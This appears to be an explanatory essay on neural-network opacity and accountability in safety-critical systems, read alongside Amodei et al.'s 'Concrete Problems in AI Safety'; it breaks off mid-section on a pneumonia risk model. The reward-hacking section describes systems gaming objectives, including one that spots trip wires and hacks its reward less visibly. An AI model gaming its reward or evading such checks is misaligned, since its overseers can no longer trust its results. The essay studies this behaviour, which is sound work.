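# Black-box neural networks and accountability in safety-critical systems, read with Amodei et al. (2016), "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

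## Black boxes, accountability and safety-critical systems

A deep neural network is a computer program that computes its output through many layers of weighted sums. Programmers do not write the weights; a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Such networks are used to read X-rays, steer cars and write software. They are black boxes, meaning that anyone can observe their inputs and outputs, but nobody can say why a particular input led to a particular output, not even designers who can print every number inside the network. This property is called opacity.

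Opacity matters most in safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the engineer Nusser on why the bar is higher there: often nobody can put a wrong decision right afterwards. When a patient dies, a court or a regulator will ask why, and the people who built the system may have nothing to say. The argument from opacity turns this worry into a conclusion about use. If the designers cannot explain a decision, it runs, no one can properly answer for it, and so the system should not be used where safety matters. (*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, comes at learning systems from another side, that of accidents, which it sorts into five problems.)

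### How a network computes

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, an insulin pump has two glucose sensors. Each sends a 1 if it reads the patient's blood sugar as high and a 0 otherwise. A tiny network should output 1, which halts the pump, exactly when the sensors disagree. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". Cinar and Gaussier (2020) use it in their lecture slides, *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, to teach the network design used here, which has two inputs, a hidden layer of two units, and one output.

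A hidden unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through the function max(0, z), which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. That last step looks trivial, but the network cannot do without it. For any plain weighted sum f, the values f(0,0) + f(1,1) and f(1,0) + f(0,1) are always equal, whereas the pump needs the first pair to add up to 0 and the second to 2. With the extra step, these weights do the job, where x₁ and x₂ are the sensor signals, h₁ and h₂ the hidden units and y the output:

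h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A reader can understand a network this small from its weights. The unit h₁ counts how many sensors report high sugar, h₂ responds only when both do, and the output uses the count but cancels it when both report high. An engineer can therefore explain that the pump halted because one sensor read high and the other did not.

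But nobody could work out that account of the network's insides from its outputs alone. Suppose a second network has h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂. It gives the same answers as the first on all four normal inputs, so no test on those inputs can tell the two apart. Yet it doesn't count anything, since each hidden unit is positive only when one particular sensor reads higher than the other. The difference matters if a fault makes both sensors send 0.5. The sensors agree, so the pump should keep running, and the second network outputs 0, but the first outputs 1 and halts the pump.

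Training would find such weights without anyone choosing them. Suppose the output weights start at 1 and −1 instead of 1 and −2, and the hidden layer is held fixed for simplicity. On the input (1, 1) the network gives 2 − 1 = 1, where the right answer is 0. The training procedure measures how strongly each weight affects the error and moves each weight a small step the opposite way. For half the squared error, this effect is the error times the hidden unit's value, which is 2 for one weight and 1 for the other. With a step size of 0.1 the weights become 0.8 and −1.1, and the output falls to 1.6 − 1.1 = 0.5. The same step makes the answer for (1, 0) worse, lowering it from 1 to 0.8, but later steps on that example will pull it back. The procedure adjusts the weights only to reduce the error, without any reference to sensors or disagreement.

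A deep network repeats this arithmetic many times, with many more weights. The textbook section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* writes it as f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₁(x))), where each f is a layer and n is the depth. A colour photograph 224 pixels square enters a network as 150,528 numbers, so one layer of 1,000 units, each connected to all of them, would need about 150 million weights. An engineer could still write out every multiplication for a single photograph. The result would be a true and complete causal history of the output, but it may not contain a line that corresponds to anything a person would give as a reason, such as a shadow on a lung.

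Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, think "black box" is not quite the right term, because researchers understand the mathematics and can look up any parameter. But researchers can't link those millions or billions of numbers to the concepts people care about, such as why a model mistook a cat for a dog. Rudner and Toner compare this with a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. Each parameter in that model belongs to one variable, so its size shows how much an extra year of age or schooling adds to the prediction. A rule-based autopilot is also easy to follow, because someone can look back and see which condition triggered which correction.

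The complaint that neural networks are black boxes is older than deep learning. MIRI quotes Rodvold, who wrote in 1999 that inspecting a network's weights and connections gives developers little explicit information about why it produced a result.

### Sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's often-cited 2016 taxonomy separates three largely unrelated reasons for calling a system opaque: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the scale and learned structure of the model itself. A bank that knows how its scoring program works but refuses to tell the applicant is keeping a secret, and a court can order it to disclose the information. A program whose code is public may still mean nothing to someone who cannot read code, but an expert witness can help explain it. Neither remedy helps much with scale and learned structure. Even if the company publishes all 150 million weights and has its designers testify,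 the designers will be looking at the same numbers as everyone else. The argument from opacity relies only on this third source, which is the one that concerns designers.

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) describes opacity as a relation between a system and a person, so it always matters who cannot see the reasons. He calls it shallow when the person affected does not know the reasons but the institution could find them out. In standard opacity, the experts do not know them either, and in deep opacity, they could not possibly know. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw a similar line between opacity in practice and opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice if it has too many connections for anyone to go through before a retrained version replaces it. It is opaque in principle if training has fixed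 part of the program so that no human can tell which elements came from the designers and which from the data. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

The claim that designers cannot explain an output with the tools they have may stop being true if interpretability research makes it easier for people to understand how a model produces its outputs. The claim that no designer could ever explain the output is much stronger and needs much stronger support.

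### What accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face good or bad consequences as a result. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional association or a journalist. This definition is narrower than the common use of "accountability", which often means little more than good behaviour.

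Suppose a large network, rather than the toy one above, sets the insulin pump's dose, and the pump gives a fatal overdose. The manufacturer must first tell the regulator what the pump did, how the company tested it, and why the company thought it fit for sale. The regulator can then question whether that account is adequate. Finally, it passes judgement and might withdraw the pump's approval. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the manufacturer is only volunteering information. The forum need not impose them itself, since many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone and still obtain redress.

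Openness alone does not meet this definition. A manufacturer that posts its model's weights online has been transparent, but it has not answered to anyone until a particular forum examines it. Accountability in Bovens's sense also concerns past conduct, so consulting patients before the launch does not count, even if it is sensible.

Accountability is often confused with causal responsibility, legal liability and blame. Causal responsibility concerns only what caused the harm. A power surge can be causally responsible for an overdose, but it can't be held accountable because nobody can question it. Legal liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and some legal systems place it on a manufacturer without proof of fault. A company can pay damages in full without explaining itself to anyone. Blame is a moral judgement that someone acted badly, whereas an actor can go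 through the whole process of accountability and come out with approval, since, as Bovens notes, forums often judge conduct positively.

To judge the overdose, the regulator would want to know roughly the following:

- what readings the network received and what dose it put out;
- who built the pump, who approved it and who switched it on;
- what those people knew beforehand about how often, and in what conditions, it fails;
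- why these readings led to this dose, and whether slightly different readings would have changed it;
- whether that is a good reason by the standards of medicine;
- whether anyone could have stepped in.

When a system is opaque, the logs, names and test records are still available, but nobody can explain why the readings led to the dose or judge whether the reason was a good one. Müller traces the whole worry about black boxes to this problem. People who ask why a decision was made want to know what justified it as well as what caused it, and they ask for most where the stakes are high, as in court or in safety-critical work. (European data-protection law contains a right to an explanation, though lawyers dispute how far it reaches.) He adds that the people who relied on the machine, rather than the machine itself, are expected to explain their decisions. This fits Bovens's definition, under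 which actors must justify their own conduct.

### The responsibility gap

The philosophical form of the problem comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do in normal use and so transfers control to the operator. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the usual way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles do not explode in normal use.

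Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement because they reduce the manufacturer's control without increasing the operator's. A conventional programmer can inspect every statement in her program, so she is responsible for its errors. Someone who trains a neural network cannot directly interpret its matrix of weights, and can only infer what it has learned by trying out test patterns. If the machine also keeps learning in use, its behaviour comes to depend on surroundings she never saw. Matthias says she has changed from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". A responsibility gap arises when nobody has enough control over what the machine does to bear responsibility for it.

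Matthias gives the example of a neural network that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made missed cancers highly improbable and accepted more false alarms in return. When a healthy patient gets a cancer diagnosis, the programmer can say that the best she could do was shift the errors to the less dangerous side. Having an experienced pathologist confirm each result would solve the problem, but the network is intended for clinics that do not have one. Matthias also does not think that good average performance answers the question of responsibility, because it does not rule out the particular error at issue.

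The responsibility gap that Matthias describes does not come from opacity alone. Many of his examples, such as an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in its building, keep changing after the sale, which is partly why their behavior can't be predicted. A network whose weights stay fixed after the sale does not have that problem, though its weights are just as hard to read. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, so his "gap" covers both blame and liability. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators if it failed to advertise the dangers. It would then be responsible for the decision to sell, which a person made, but not for what the elevator did.

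### The argument from opacity

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone who is to answer for a harmful decision must know why the system produced it.
2. The designers of a deep neural network cannot know why it produced a particular decision.
3. So no one can properly answer for the harmful decisions of a deep neural network.
4. So deep neural networks should stay out of safety-critical use.

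The first premise is common in the technical literature. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis in computer science, states that when an AI system causes harm, people must be able to trace its reasoning to diagnose the fault and assign responsibility. The second premise is the claim about scale and learned structure, which can take the weaker or the stronger form described above. Getting from these premises to (3) also requires assuming that nobody else, such as the hospital or the regulator, knows more about the network than its designers do, and that "decision" means the network's output rather than the human decision to deploy the network.

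Unlike the lines above it, which concern what people can know and do, line (4) is a claim about what ought to happen. It therefore needs a further premise, that a system should stay out of safety-critical use unless someone can answer for what it decides. People who accept much of the rest disagree here. Matthias considers giving up learning machines and dismisses it as unrealistic, because simpler programs cannot do the work that modern societies want done. Wood and Rebera argue that people with good judgement and enough knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly without being able to see inside it. Rudner and Toner come closer to (4), but they suggest only that the best option for now may be to stick with simpler and more interpretable models "whenever possible", which leaves open what to do when it is not possible.

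Whether opacity actually keeps networks out of use is another question, separate from the merits of the argument. A regulator may license an opaque system that (4) would forbid, and a hospital may reject one because its doctors dislike it.

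## The five accident problems of Amodei et al. (2016) and what they say about opacity

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) defines an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system that carries it out produces harmful and unexpected results. The definition excludes sabotage and deliberate misuse, which the paper lists as separate research topics. It also excludes harm that a company foresees and accepts, because that harm is expected. An accident doesn't require an opaque system. If a cleaning robot floods an office because a programmer misplaced a decimal point, that is an accident, even though anyone who reads the program can find the mistake.

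Amodei et al. (2016) sort accidents by where the error entered. Most learning systems have an objective function, a formula that scores their behaviour, and training pushes them towards higher scores. The designer may write the wrong formula, in which case even perfect learning from unlimited data would end in harm. The designer may instead know the right objective, or know whom to ask, but find it impractical to check often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few cases. Finally, the objective may be right but the learning faulty, because there were too few data, the data were badly chosen, or the model was too simple.

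Five research problems fall under these three headings, and a fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates each of them. Amodei called the robot a parable in an interview (Conn, 2016). Many of the examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself towards actions that earn more. Amodei et al. expect the problems to grow as systems become more autonomous. A program that only makes recommendations to a person can usually do limited harm, whereas one that runs an industrial process may do harm that nobody can correct.

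Amodei and colleagues write about preventing accidents and do not ask what anyone could find out after one. Suppose the robot has hurt somebody and a safety inspector has to establish why. A deep neural network controls the robot, and the robot's designers wrote the reward function by hand.

### Side effects and reward hacking

A robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and the quickest route goes through a vase. Because the reward depends only on the box, everything else in the room implicitly has no value, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out sockets or scrape walls, and they cannot list every kind of damage. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of negative side effects.

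If the vase lands on a visitor's foot, the inspector can read the reward function and see that it contains nothing about vases. She can learn a good deal about the designers' conduct from this, but not whether the network detected the vase and hit it anyway or failed to distinguish it from the background. If the network detected it, the designers need a different objective, and if it didn't, they may need a better camera or more training pictures. She can't find the answer by reading the weights, because nothing in them is labelled "vase". She can narrow the question down by putting vases in the robot's path, though the robot may steer around them in a laboratory because of a cue missing from the office.

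The paper's proposed remedies have their own difficulties. A penalty on any change from the room's starting state would give the robot a reason to resist changes made by other people. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stood still works better, but a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely stop. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests learning a general penalty for disruption from many different tasks. That may well prevent more broken vases, but it would give the inspector a second learned component to understand, since she would have to find out what it had learned to treat as damage.

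Reward hacking means scoring well on the formal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes with clean floors, it can pour the bleach down the drain. In one real case, engineers used a genetic algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the best, to evolve a circuit that would keep time. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby PC.

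The inspector faces a difficulty similar to that of the two insulin-pump networks, which agreed on every normal input but worked differently inside. A network that has learned to clean and one that has learned to keep dirt out of view may behave alike in a tidy test office and differ only where hiding a mess is easier than removing it. Investigators faced much the same problem with real language-model agents in 2026. One proposal in the paper does not require inspecting the weights. Designers deliberately plant a loophole as a trip wire and watch whether the system uses it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warns that a capable enough system might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while hacking its reward in less obvious ways.

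Opacity does more damage here than in the vase case. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but it gives the reason. Nobody can write a formula for an abstract goal such as "tidy", so designers may have to train a neural network to compute the reward. The inspector can't read that network as she could read the rule that ignored the vase, so she may be unable to say even what the designers told the robot to do.

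### Oversight, exploration and unfamiliar data

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system whose behaviour takes too much effort to check often. The paper's cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could get every case right by asking the owner, but few people would want a robot that asks questions every two minutes, so it has to ask a few times and learn to predict the other answers. In Conn's interview, Amodei gives the example of a concert ticket, which is rubbish only if the concert has passed. The paper mainly suggests training systems that see their true reward on only a small share of attempts, perhaps a tenth, and must learn to judge the rest from signs of success that are easier to observe.

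Suppose the robot throws away a strip of heart tablets. The inspector can get the list of questions that the owner answered, but not the rule that the network learned from the answers. The rule might be to discard anything small and crinkly, or anything on the floor. Without knowing the rule, she can't tell whether the mistake was a one-off or is likely to happen again. She also faces the same practical limits as the owner, because she can't test the robot on every object in the building.

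With safe exploration, the logs may help the inspector before she gets to the weights. A learning system sometimes has to take actions that don't look best in order to learn their effects, and a robot experimenting with ways to mop might push a wet mop into a socket. Some common training methods explore by picking actions at random. If the log records a random pick, the network did not choose the action, and the inspector should ask who let the robot experiment near live sockets. If the network did choose it, she has to turn to the weights, which she can't interpret.

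Designers often deal with this danger through a fixed rule. A robot helicopter that is learning to fly can switch to a hard-coded climbing routine when it gets too close to the ground. Such a rule is easy to read and to defend to a regulator. Amodei and colleagues think fixed rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

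The fifth problem is distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in use. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors may use chemicals that are far too harsh for an office. Besides performing poorly, the system may stay confident while it fails. Amodei and colleagues had seen this themselves in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their wrong answers. In medicine, a confident misdiagnosis might never reach a human reviewer if the reviewer sees only the cases that the system marks as doubtful.

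### A worked example of distributional shift

A hypothetical network reads two types of medical scan and is much better at one because its developer had few examples of the other.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans in training | 90% | 10% |
| Share of scans in use | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 60% |

Before the sale, the developer tests the network on fresh scans in the same 90/10 mix and finds an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915, or 91.5%. At the clinic that buys it, 70% of scans are type B, so the accuracy is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705, or 70.5%. The network is as accurate as before on each type of scan, and its error rate rises from 8.5% to 29.5% only because the mix changed.

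A developer who knows the clinic's mix can predict this. The method is importance weighting, which counts each old example more or less heavily according to how common its kind is in the new setting. If p₀(x) is the probability of an input x in training and p*(x) its probability in use, the weight is p*(x)/p₀(x). For type A this gives 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, and for type B it gives 0.7/0.1 = 7. (These weights treat all the scans of one type alike, which assumes that the clinic's type-A scans resemble the developer's, and likewise for type B.)

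Suppose the developer's test set has 1,000 scans. The network gets 855 of the 900 type-A scans right and 60 of the 100 type-B scans. The weighted count of correct answers is 855 × 1/3 + 60 × 7 = 285 + 420 = 705 out of 1,000, the same 70.5% as before. For this calculation, the developer needs no diagnoses from the clinic, only the number of scans of each type it handles. She can use the same weights to retrain the network.

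The method becomes less reliable when the two settings differ greatly. If only 10 of the 1,000 test scans had been type B, each would have a weight of 70, and one lucky answer would move the estimate by seven percentage points. If none had been, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Amodei and colleagues note that the estimate's variance is very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close.

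They worry more about the covariate-shift assumption, on which the calculation depends. The assumption is that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), where y is the correct diagnosis. That is, a given scan has the same probability of each diagnosis in both places, and only the mix of scans differs. Suppose that in the clinic's region another disease often leaves the same shadow on type-B scans, so the network is right about only 40% of them. The true accuracy is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 56.5%. But the scans look exactly as they did before, so the weights are the same and the developer still calculates 70.5%.

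Only correct diagnoses from the clinic could reveal the difference, and the developer does not have any. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls the assumption untestable for this reason, since designers usually have plenty of labelled data during training and little or none once the system is in use. A clinic willing to pay for biopsies on a few hundred patients could test it. Without such a test, nothing in the network's outputs or the developer's statistics would show that the network is failing.

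Even an engineer who understood the network completely could still miss this failure. She could say that the network responds to a certain shadow, but not what the shadow means in a region where she has no diagnoses. Her explanation could still help a local doctor, who might know about the other disease and see the danger at once.

### What the paper says about transparency

Transparency is not one of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues give it one line in Section 8, on related efforts, in a list with privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy. There they ask how people can understand what complicated machine learning systems are doing. They were aware of work on the subject, since two of the four works cited in that line are by Chris Olah, a co-author. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), the co-authors' announcement of the paper, covers the five problems but not transparency.

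The word "transparency" also comes up in two of the technical proposals, where it concerns what the robot does rather than what its weights mean. One would train a robot to act so that an observer can easily infer its goal. In the other, an agent that gets rare but reliable feedback may have an incentive to communicate openly, because hiding a mess under the rug would make the more readily available signs of success useless to it.

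"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not discuss accountability. In Conn's interview, the risk researcher Seth Baum wonders whether one can really hold a company or its programmers liable for harm they did not want, then asks Amodei to say more about the paper. Amodei talks about the paper and does not return to liability.

So anyone who cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the argument from opacity is extending the paper. It does not say that a system should stay out of safety-critical use until somebody can explain its decisions. Amodei and his co-authors expect AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial and propose experiments to make it safer. Amodei came closer to the argument in a later essay, where he wrote that better interpretability could help set bounds on the errors a model might make. He added that the inability to see inside models is already a legal obstacle to some uses, such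 as mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions.

### Incomplete objectives and the need for explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) make the best-known connection between accidents and opacity in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, which cites the 2016 paper among works on safety. They observe that people want more from a system than accuracy, and that much of what they want, including safety, is hard to quantify. For example, nobody can write down every test that a partly self-driving car would have to pass. When there is no formal check, people fall back on explanations, because if a system can give its reasoning, someone can judge whether that reasoning is sound.

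Doshi-Velez and Kim call the underlying problem incompleteness, a gap between the problem people care about and the problem they have formalised. It differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and plan accordingly. They can't do this for an incomplete objective, because the missing part was never formalised. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. The cleaning robot's objective is incomplete in the same way, because it covers moving the box but omits the vase.

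An explanation can reveal such a gap. If a doctor learns that the system recommended a drug only because of its effect on cholesterol, she can object that this patient never finishes a course of tablets. She doesn't need a formula for sticking to treatment to notice that the system left it out. This is a good argument for interpretability, and it applies most directly to the two problems about wrong objectives. Interpretability helps less with the foreign disease in the scan example, where the missing fact was about the world.

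Doshi-Velez and Kim do, however, exempt some systems from the need for explanation. These are systems whose errors have no significant consequences, and systems whose problem people have studied and validated so well in real use that they trust the decisions, even if these are imperfect. Their examples include aircraft collision avoidance, which is highly safety-critical. (Amodei and colleagues also mention it, as a case where researchers had formally verified the system, and add that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning.) Someone who accepts this exemption can't also hold that unexplained decisions are always unacceptable where lives are at stake. They still have to decide how much testing would justify the same trust in a neural network, and the scan example suggests that testing in the wrong place justifies very little.

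The kind of explanation also matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for one decision, from global interpretability, which means knowing what patterns a model has learned in general. An inspector looking into an injury needs the local kind, but a regulator deciding whether to license the next thousand robots would benefit more from the global kind, which even a good account of one accident may not provide.

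There is also no settled test of whether an explanation is good. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a paper from the same period, argues that researchers use the word "interpretability" without an agreed meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose to measure explanations by what they help people do. In the most demanding test, experts perform a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and researchers check whether the explanations help them catch errors. In a less demanding test, ordinary people see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output. The least demanding test involves no people and scores a formal stand-in for clarity, such as how few variables a model uses. This makes sense only if someone has already shown that the stand-in tracks human understanding.

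Misleading explanations can be worse than none. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) recall in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which added to the confusion. They argue that an AI that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to fix than one that gives misleading information about the problem.

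### General causes and blame

In its discussion of reward hacking, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests seeing wrong objectives "as emerging from general causes" that make the right objective hard to choose. It rejects the view that hiring better designers would be a simple cure. A robot that sees only part of the office can satisfy any reward based on what it sees by looking away. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions tends to stop doing so once a system pushes hard on it, which economists know as Goodhart's law. Larger systems also have more places for loopholes, just as longer programs have more bugs.

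"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents this as a reason to research the causes and draws no conclusion about blame. But it does have implications for blame, and they conflict. If a competent team would probably have made the same mistake, it is harder to call this team incompetent. The team might even cite Matthias's principle that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and argue that it did not know the robot would pour bleach down the drain.

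That defence has become weaker since 2016. The designers may not have foreseen the bleach, but a widely read paper had described how systems exploit measures of this kind, so they had reason to look for such behaviour before the sale and to watch for it afterwards. A type of accident is easier to foresee when its cause is more general. The manufacturer must then answer for its choice of objective, its testing and its decision to sell, rather than for the particular output, which it perhaps could not have predicted. Amodei et al. leave room for this view in their discussion of side effects, where they write that good technical methods would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers about how each system might fail.

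When an accident has many causes, it is harder to identify who was at fault. Williams and Yampolskiy list the owner, operator, manufacturer and designer of an AI system among those who might be. They draw on Charles Perrow's 1984 normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts will eventually have accidents that their operators cannot understand at the time. They therefore advise examining the properties of the whole system instead of looking for a single root cause. This is sensible advice for preventing the next accident, but a regulator deciding whether to withdraw an approval still needs to know who did what.

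### Accidents outside the taxonomy

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object that real failures differ from those in the taxonomy. They match three of the five problems (safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight) with real incidents. In their view, the taxonomy focuses on the designer's control over the system, but the trouble often lies in how organisations build, test and maintain a system and explain it to its users.

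One of Raji and Dobbe's cases is the fatal crash of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car was driving on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. But the US National Transportation Safety Board also named overreliance on automation among the causes, and found that the car's monitoring of the driver's hands on the steering wheel did not keep him engaged. Raji and Dobbe read the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe similarly, as a failure of safety culture more than of software.

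They add that the people who cause harmful side effects often foresee them. Netflix used viewers' records in a public competition to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. A company that knowingly sacrifices other people's interests has not had an accident as the 2016 paper defines it, so the paper's taxonomy does not cover what the company did.

Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a Watson tool meant to recommend cancer treatments. According to Raji and Dobbe, health privacy laws prevented Watson from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help and slow to change. When a new drug proved very effective against tumours with a certain mutation,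 regulators approved it on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

Parts of this account are questionable. Dark Daily, a trade publication, quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that Watson could not extract information from patients' electronic records as researchers had expected, which is a different problem from being denied access to them. Best Practice AI quotes the project's former leader, Chin, as saying that teaching a machine to read a record was much harder than anyone had thought. She called Watson's lack of a network of institutions to supply enough patient data a showstopper. The dates are also wrong. Raji and Dobbe attribute the project's end to Watson's inflexibility about the drug, which they date to 2018, but the article they cite for the end of the project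 appeared in 2017.

This tool is also easy to confuse with Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* describes how human overseers laboriously told that system which patients should get which treatment. Fortune (2018) relayed a report that the training cases were hypothetical, not drawn from real patients. No patients were harmed, and IBM disputed the report as inaccurate and out of date.

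Watson is thus a weak example of an accident, since by Raji and Dobbe's account no physician trusted the Houston tool enough to use it on actual patients. It is a better example of their general point, because the people who explained the failure cited medical records, missing partner hospitals and (in the University of Texas review that Raji and Dobbe cite) procurement procedures, and did not have to interpret any of the model's weights. If many failures are like this, opacity is a smaller obstacle to accountability than the argument from opacity assumes, because a hospital or manufacturer can account for most of what it did in ordinary language.

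Defenders of the taxonomy can reply that Amodei and colleagues never claimed to cover everything that can go wrong, and that their definition of accidents allows for implementation errors. They can also object that Raji and Dobbe stretch some of the categories. In the 2016 paper, safe exploration concerns a system that tries actions to learn what they do, and a company that collects driving data from its customers' cars is not obviously doing that. Raji and Dobbe also leave out reward hacking and distributional shift, although a treatment tool that cannot keep up with a new drug looks like a fairly clear case of distributional shift.

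*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) updates the research agenda, dividing the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which here means reducing the hazards of deployment. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both this paper and the 2016 one. The new list partly addresses Raji and Dobbe's concerns, but it is still a list of technical problems and leaves out who should be accountable to whom.

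The defenders' best reply uses Raji and Dobbe's own material. The Tesla driver had to be ready to take over because the car could miss a truck, so the institutional and technical failures were parts of the same accident. Raji and Dobbe note that people find it hard to stay alert, or to know when to overrule a system, if nobody has clearly told them its limits. A manufacturer that doesn't know what its network relies on will have trouble explaining those limits to drivers.

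## The pneumonia risk model that was kept out of the clinic

In the 1990s, researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors have to decide whether to admit a pneumonia patient or prescribe antibiotics at home, and a good forecast would help. Low-risk patients are usually more comfortable at home, and treating them there costs far less. The network was among the most accurate models the researchers had, but they decided not to try it on patients.

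Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. They used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma. The team built the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One method was logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings and converts the sum into a probability. Another produced if-then rules. The neural network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights, which is tiny by today's standards, but the team still counted its "black-box nature" as a weakness, along with the difficulty of adding medical knowledge that the data lacked.

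The researchers used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of those patients had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of that group had died, regardless of the model used. For groups of between 10% and 60% of the patients, the eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of one another. The network did well, but the researchers would have needed a far larger test to distinguish its performance from logistic regression's with confidence.

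Later papers on the project report accuracy as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 60% and 20%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 30%, 10% and 5%. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The model ranks every pair correctly except 20% against 30%, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

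*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) puts the network's lead over logistic regression at about 0.02 on these patients and much higher, 0.86 against 0.77, on a second set. The wider lead matches the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), but it overstates the network's advantage. In that study, logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, perhaps because of how it selected variables. With 800 patients, the network led by only 0.033. On the full training set, the rule-based model, which people could read, scored 0.851 against the network's 0.863, and the difference was not statistically significant.

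### The asthma rule

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program that learned the rules. A typical rule classed patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood as low risk, and another classed anyone with very low blood pressure as high risk. Doctors can check rules like these against what they know.

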